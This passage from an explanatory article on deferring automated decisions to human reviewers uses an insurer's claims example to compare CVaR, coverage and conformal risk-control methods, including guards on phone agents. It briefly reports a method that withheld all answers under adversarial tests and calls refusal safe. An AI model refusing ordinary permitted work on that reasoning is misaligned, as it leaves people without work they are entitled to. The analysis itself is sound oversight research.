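With rising costs, cutting coverage from 100% to 80% reduces CVaR from $1,000 to $100 because staff take over all the expensive errors. With falling costs, the same cut raises CVaR from $1,660 to $2,000. At full coverage, the worst 1% is 100 claims, made up of 80 confident errors at $2,000 each and 20 errors at $300 each. At 80% coverage, the worst 1% is just the 80 confident errors.

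That rise makes no claimant worse off, because the machine makes the same 80 expensive errors and they form a larger share of a smaller pool. An insurer comparing coverage levels should therefore look at the worst 100 of all 10,000 claims, including those its staff decide. If staff make 45 errors in the middle band at $300 each, the average for the worst 100 is $1,660 at both 80% and 100% coverage, because deferral based on confidence doesn't prevent any of the 80 expensive errors.

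The choice of fraction can also reverse the result. With falling costs, CVaR for the worst 10% of automated claims rises from $200 at 80% coverage to $238 at full coverage. The worst 10% includes every error, so CVaR is ten times the average harm per claim. In the row with equal costs, CVaR for the worst 1% stays at $300 even though the number of errors grows from 80 to 500, because at least 1% of claims are wrong at every coverage level.

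*Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR to judge a filter that keeps the language model's answers that agree most with its other answers. One of the paper's tests requires the dropped answers to have a higher CVaR than the kept ones by a set amount. At 80% coverage, the insurer's confidence score would pass such a test with rising costs, where the CVaR is $1,000 for the deferred claims and $100 for the automated ones. It would fail with falling costs, where the CVaRs are $300 and $2,000. However, the paper measures severity by how far an answer's wording is from a reference answer, and a one-word difference can do the most harm.

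CVaR is hard to estimate from an audit, which also limits any procedure that sets a threshold to control it. Suppose the insurer checks 1,000 of the 8,000 automated claims in the falling-cost example and estimates CVaR by averaging the losses on the worst ten. If it finds only six errors, its estimate is $1,200. If it finds 14, its estimate is $2,000, the true figure. The estimate can be too low but never too high, and it averages about $1,770 across samples.

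A single enormous error causes a bigger problem. Suppose one of the 80 confident errors costs $1 million instead of $2,000, which raises the true CVaR to $14,475. The audit has a seven-in-eight chance of missing that claim and estimating the CVaR at $2,000 or less. If it includes the claim, the estimate is about $100,000. The insurer can avoid this by checking every automated claim above some large amount and sampling the rest, but only if the file shows how much an error could cost.

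## Choosing how much to automate

An organisation can use the deferral rule to choose its coverage once it has estimated how often its machine and its staff make errors and how much harm those errors do. The best coverage is the share of cases in which a review would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

### Coverage in the claims example

Suppose a review costs the insurer $20, and clerks get 0.5% of claims wrong in the first band, 3% in the middle band and 40% in the last. Suppose also that a clerk's error costs as much as a machine's error in the same band. Reviewing a middle-band claim lowers the chance of error from 12% to 3%. If an error in that band costs $300, the review prevents $27 of expected harm. The table shows the same calculation for all three bands and all three cost patterns.

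| Cost of an error in the first, middle and last band | Harm prevented by a review in the first band | In the middle band | In the last band | Best coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100, $300, $1,000 | $0.50 | $27 | $80 | 80% |
| $300, $300, $300 | $1.50 | $27 | $24 | 80% |
| $2,000, $300, $100 | $10 | $27 | $8 | 85% |

If errors cost the same in every band, or cost more in later bands, the insurer should review the last two bands. If confident errors cost the most, it should review only the middle band, because errors in the last band are common but cheap, and clerks would prevent few of them. In that case, too, the best claims to automate aren't simply the most confident ones.

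An insurer that only moves a confidence threshold up and down can miss this. These are the yearly totals of harm and review costs:

| Claims reviewed | Coverage | Rising costs | Equal costs | Falling costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | $302,000 | $150,000 | $238,000 |
| Last band | 95% | $272,000 | $148,000 | $244,000 |
| Last two bands | 80% | $261,500 | $137,500 | $233,500 |
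| Middle band only | 85% | $291,500 | $139,500 | $227,500 |
| All | 0% | $417,500 | $285,500 | $313,500 |

With falling costs, an insurer that automates every claim would lose $6,000 if it began reviewing the 500 most doubtful ones. It might conclude that reviews lose money, although reviewing the next 1,500 claims instead would save $10,500.

The best coverage also changes if some reviews cost more than others. A clerk needs 15 minutes to review a claim in the middle band and an hour for one in the last band. If the average review across both bands costs $20, a review costs about $11 in the middle band and $46 in the last. If all errors cost the same, the last band is no longer worth reviewing, and the best coverage rises from 80% to 85%.

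The insurer also doesn't know the error rates exactly. In a sample of 500 claims, the clerks' advantage in the last band is 8 percentage points, give or take 6. With equal costs, a review there could prevent between $6 and $42 of harm, so the insurer can't tell from the sample whether it is worth $20.

### A guaranteed error rate

Many organisations can't put a price on their errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of pricing a self-driving car's decision to hand control back to the driver. Their method, selection with guaranteed risk, asks instead for the highest acceptable error rate among automated cases. It works like this:

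1. Take *m* cases with known right answers that played no part in training the machine, and sort them by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list. Count the *n* cases that reach it and the *k* errors among them.
3. Find the error rate *b* at which the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer would be only δ′. This means solving Σ (*n* choose *j*)·*b*ʲ·(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k*.
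4. If *b* is below the target, lower the threshold to automate more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range of the search each time.

The search tries about log₂ *m* thresholds, so δ′ is the total accepted chance of failure, δ, divided by that number. If there are no errors, step 3 is the calculation behind the rule of three.

Say the insurer has 1,250 labelled claims, and the 1,000 most confident include 10 errors. With a 5% chance of failure split across 11 thresholds, *b* is about 2.1%, so a machine that really gets 1% of those claims wrong would fail a 2% target.

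Geifman and El-Yaniv had about 5,000 labelled photographs in ten classes, and accepted a failure chance of only 0.1%. These are three of their results on fresh photographs:

| Target error rate | Coverage | Observed error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% |

The method met its target each time. But loosening the target from 5% to 6% automated another 1.9% of the photographs, and judging by the counts, the network got about half of those wrong. Limiting the average error rate does not limit marginal risk. The insurer's machine has an overall error rate of exactly 5%, so with enough data, a 5% target would allow it to automate almost everything, regardless of how many errors the clerks could have prevented.

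The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the future ones are independent draws from the same mix. It also counts every error equally.

### A guaranteed average harm

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, can limit harm instead of errors. For each labelled claim, let *L* be the harm the machine would do by deciding it, or zero if the machine would defer it. Let *B* be the largest possible harm from one claim. The insurer chooses the highest coverage at which

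(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The extra *B* treats the next claim as if it will be the worst one possible. In return, the expected harm from the next claim is at most α, however good or bad the confidence score is. (A bad score costs the insurer coverage instead.)

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the claims must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails if a new kind of claim appears only later. Second, no loss may exceed *B*. Third, raising the threshold must never increase the loss on any claim, which holds here because deferring a claim only removes the machine's error.

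The method needs more labelled claims when the largest possible loss is higher. If the worst error costs $100,000 and the insurer wants errors to cost at most $10 a claim on average, it needs at least 9,999 labelled claims before it can automate anything, even if the machine made no mistakes on them.

An average of $10 over 10,000 claims allows $100,000 of harm a year, whether it comes from a thousand errors of $100 each or one error of $100,000. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples of labelled claims that the insurer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold whose average harm exceeds α for as long as the insurer uses it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is stronger here because it limits the chance of getting such a threshold.

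The formula divides by all claims, including deferred ones. A regulator may care more about the error rate among automated claims. Raising the threshold can increase that rate, because the insurer may defer more right answers than wrong ones. The original method can then miss its target error rate by any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) corrects for this by measuring how far the chosen threshold moves when one labelled case is left out. If one case can move the threshold a long way, the user has to aim for a stricter target.

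In a test with 1,000 labelled photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy from just below the target to just above it. The correction was estimated by resampling the photographs, and Angelopoulos has not proved that such estimates are reliable in general.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) handles the same problem by considering only a fixed list of thresholds, and finds that longer lists need larger samples. An insurer choosing among 80%, 85% and 95% coverage therefore needs less data than one fine-tuning its threshold.

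### Limits on the worst losses

An insurer worried about disastrous losses can limit CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases (a stated fraction of the total), instead of the overall average. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this with conformal risk control. CVaR is the minimum of a formula over a variable *t*, so any fixed *t* gives a figure at least as high as CVaR. That figure is an ordinary average of a transformed loss, so conformal risk control can keep it, and therefore CVaR, below a limit. The user must choose *t* from separate data. The losses must still be bounded and exchangeable, and each must move in only one direction as the threshold changes.

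Yeh and colleagues tested this on a battery that earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. A network forecast the next day's prices, and a safety setting scaled down all the planned trades, to zero if necessary. The method kept the worst losses within the limit at every setting tested. Accounting for the limit while training the network, instead of imposing it afterwards, improved the average result by 7% to 23%.

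In another of their tests, they limited the average share of tumour pixels that a network missed to 1%. When they imposed the limit only after training, the network met this guarantee but wrongly marked up to 80% of the healthy pixels, so a doctor could hardly have used the result.

A CVaR limit can also permit a disaster. The worst 1% of 10,000 claims is 100 claims, so limiting their average loss to $1,000 still allows $100,000 of harm in total, which could all fall on one family and ruin it. The insurer could instead limit the loss in the worst 0.01%, a single claim, to $50,000. If the largest possible loss is $100,000, showing that the limit is met would take about 20,000 labelled claims, even if none of them contains an error.

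Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption that the future resembles the past. Their method adjusts a threshold after every outcome and takes less risk after large losses. Over *T* decisions, CVaR exceeds its limit by at most a constant divided by √*T*, even if an adversary picks the cases. They used the method to set the share of a portfolio held in stocks from 1991 to 2025. The worst losses stayed close to the target over the whole period but rose somewhat in crises such as 2008.

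This guarantee applies only in the long run, and the method can't prevent the first disaster because it reacts to losses that have already happened. It also needs data on the outcome of every decision, which an insurer seldom has.

### Agents and models that change

A software agent carrying out a task on someone's phone makes many decisions in a row, and some can't be undone, such as sending money to the wrong person. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts a second model between the agent and the phone to score the risk of each proposed action. Conformal risk control sets the score above which the system reflects, asks the user or gives up instead of acting.

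They describe a 1% setting as ensuring that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But their formula divides harmful actions by all proposed actions, including blocked ones, so if the system carries out half of the proposals, 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful. On 150 tasks designed to be dangerous, the guarded system had a measured harm rate of 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for a similar agent with no guard. The guard's advantage was in deciding when to step in. With it, the system handled 80% of the tasks correctly, compared with 44% for the unguarded agent.

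Successive actions aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) therefore treats a whole task as one case. The steps within a task may depend on each other in any way, as long as the tasks are exchangeable. This also accounts for small risks that add up over a task. If ten steps each have an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. But the labelled data must consist of complete tasks, which are much slower to collect than single actions.

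Models that keep learning pose a different problem, because a threshold tested on last month's model may not suit this month's. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital that updates its own language model every week and has promised that at most 5% of released answers will fail an automatic check. The method keeps a running bet on each possible threshold. The bet gains a little whenever an answer that meets the threshold passes the check, and loses a lot when one fails. If the threshold is unsafe, the bet has at most a 5% chance of ever growing 20-fold. The hospital can therefore look at the bets as often as it likes and use a threshold once its bet has grown enough.

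With the largest stake the method allows, each pass multiplies the bet by 1.026 and each failure halves it. The bet grows 20-fold after 116 passes with no failures, and each failure takes about 27 more passes to make up. Testing 15 thresholds at once raises the number of passes needed with no failures from 116 to about 240.

In 480 test runs on eight sets of questions, the method never exceeded its limit, and it released about half of the answers. It also stayed within the limit in 16 tests where the researchers arranged the questions to mislead it, but it released no answers in nine of them. Refusing to act is safe when the evidence is unreliable, but an operator would still need people to do the work. The limit also covers only what the automatic check can detect, and although a hospital can check a dose against a table, an insurer has no such table for deciding who started a fire.

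### Ranking reviews under a fixed budget

An office with a fixed number of reviewers has to decide which cases they see, and the most doubtful ones may be a poor choice. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank each answer by

(chance it is wrong × chance a review can repair it × severity) / cost of the review

A test comparing ranking by risk alone with ranking by review value used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and reviewers could check 144. Almost all the answers that each method selected were wrong, but about 102 of the errors chosen by review value could be repaired from the available evidence, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk.

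However, the total severity of the unreviewed errors went up. The ranking prioritised wrong numbers, which a reviewer can correct from the table, and left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of a finding. The researchers had rated these overstatements as more severe but very hard to repair.

That trade may be wrong for an insurer, because a reviewer can do good without repairing anything. A clerk who can't tell whether a refusal is right can still hold it back and phone the claimant. Park and colleagues gave no credit for stopping an answer, and they used fixed rules to decide what was repairable instead of watching people work.

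In the claims example, a budget of 500 reviews should go to the last band if costs rise and to the middle band otherwise. The ranking doesn't show whether 500 is the right number. The insurer should hire more clerks if reviewing the best remaining claim would save at least the $20 it costs, and it has too many clerks if the last review saves less than that.

### Excluding whole categories

The simplest protection against confident errors is to have people handle certain kinds of cases, regardless of the machine's confidence. An insurer might require a clerk to decide every claim about an injury or a damaged house.

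Excluding some claims from automation can save money even when reviewing their whole band would not. With falling costs, the 80 errors in the first band cost $2,000 each on average, and reviewing the whole band isn't worthwhile. But suppose 12 of them are among the band's 400 injury and house claims and cost $12,000 each, while the other 68 cost about $235 each. Clerks make half as many errors as the machine in this band, so reviewing those 400 claims would prevent about six of the large errors. That would save $72,000 for $8,000 in reviews, a far larger gain than from reviewing the middle band. The insurer should review both the 400 claims and the middle band, which lowers coverage from 85% to 81%.

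Exclusions work only if something other than the machine's judgement identifies the category. A claim form records whether the claim is about a house. On a phone screen, a dangerous action is harder to define, and hand-written rules did badly in Feng and colleagues' tests. An agent guarded by such rules had a harm rate of 24%, and the rules often interrupted it when there was no need. (A rule that only blocks actions shouldn't add harmful ones, so part of that figure may come from how the rate was calculated.)

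Categories are also crude, since the machine would have made no severe error on 388 of the 400 excluded claims. Exclusions protect only against known dangers, as do Waymo's limits on where its cars may go.

### Raising coverage in stages

The insurer doesn't have to choose its final coverage at the start. It can automate 80% of claims, record how the machine would have decided the next 500 while clerks still decide them, and automate those only if the machine does well enough.

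An office that automates claims in stages should judge each stage by the newly automated claims alone, since the overall error rate would hardly move. One workable rule is to check 100 of these claims and return the whole group to clerks if seven or more are wrong. A machine that matched the clerks' 3% error rate would fail this test about 3% of the time, and one with a 12% error rate would fail it about 96% of the time.

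The test is far too small to detect rare disasters, so the insurer still needs exclusions or larger audits for the kinds of claim that could ruin someone.

The rule for returning cases to people should also cover changes in the machine. Waymo's cars got worse around school buses after a software release, so an update is a reason to send the affected cases back to people until someone has retested the machine on them. One version of Khosravi and Huo's method similarly withdraws old approvals at set points and requires the model to qualify for them again.

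*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an existing safe policy to decide how far a new, untested one may depart from it. The user sets a tolerance for risk, and the guarantee of staying within it applies from the start of deployment. For the insurer, the safe policy would be its current division of work. Data from that policy are likely to be most informative about small changes, which is another reason to increase automation in steps.

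This approach works only if the company keeps enough staff to return to a lower level of automation. Klarna had to start hiring again when it decided that its service had suffered. An insurer that dismisses its clerks on the day it reaches 95% automation can't easily go back, even if its own rule requires it to. It would be wiser to keep them until the system has worked well at that level through a few updates and a bad winter.

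### The case for full coverage

The calculation so far treats each review as a separate $20 expense, which can understate the value of removing the last reviews. If a taxi needs a driver on one trip in a hundred, and nobody can predict which one, it has to carry a driver on every trip. Automating 99% of the driving therefore saves almost none of the wages, and most of the value comes only when no trip needs a driver.

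The same thing happens when one piece of work contains many checks. If a claim needs ten independent checks and the machine can do each one 90% of the time, only 35% of claims get through without a person. Automating nine of the checks saves very little time if a clerk still has to read the whole file to do the tenth.

Full coverage matters less when one person can help with many cases. Waymo's cars, for example, can usually wait a few seconds for help, so one remote worker can serve dozens of them. Full coverage matters most when help can't arrive in time or the helper needs to know everything that came before.

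A claims review team has fixed costs, such as managers, training and office space. Before those are counted, and compared with full automation, reviewing the best choice of bands saves $40,500 a year with rising costs, $12,500 with equal costs and $10,500 with falling costs. If the fixed costs exceed the saving, full automation is cheaper. If claimants value an immediate answer at $10, each review costs $30 once the delay is counted. The middle band is then no longer worth reviewing under any of the three patterns, and the last band is worth reviewing only with rising costs.

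People also make mistakes on the cases they keep, and reviewing the last 500 claims would waste money if clerks did no better than the machine on them. Collecting more evidence may help more with such claims, whoever decides them. At the other end of the ranking, clerks could prevent 40 of the 80 confident errors by reviewing the whole first band, but this would cost $160,000, or $4,000 per error prevented. An insurer that insists on human review of every claim could probably protect its customers better by spending the money elsewhere.

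But full coverage usually still requires people to make the random checks that reveal confident errors, establish the right answers and take over if an update goes wrong. With falling costs, reviewing the 400 injury and house claims as well as the middle band raises the yearly saving over full automation from $10,500 to $74,500, which could pay for a small team. An insurer should look for a few categories like these before it decides that the last reviewers aren't worth keeping.
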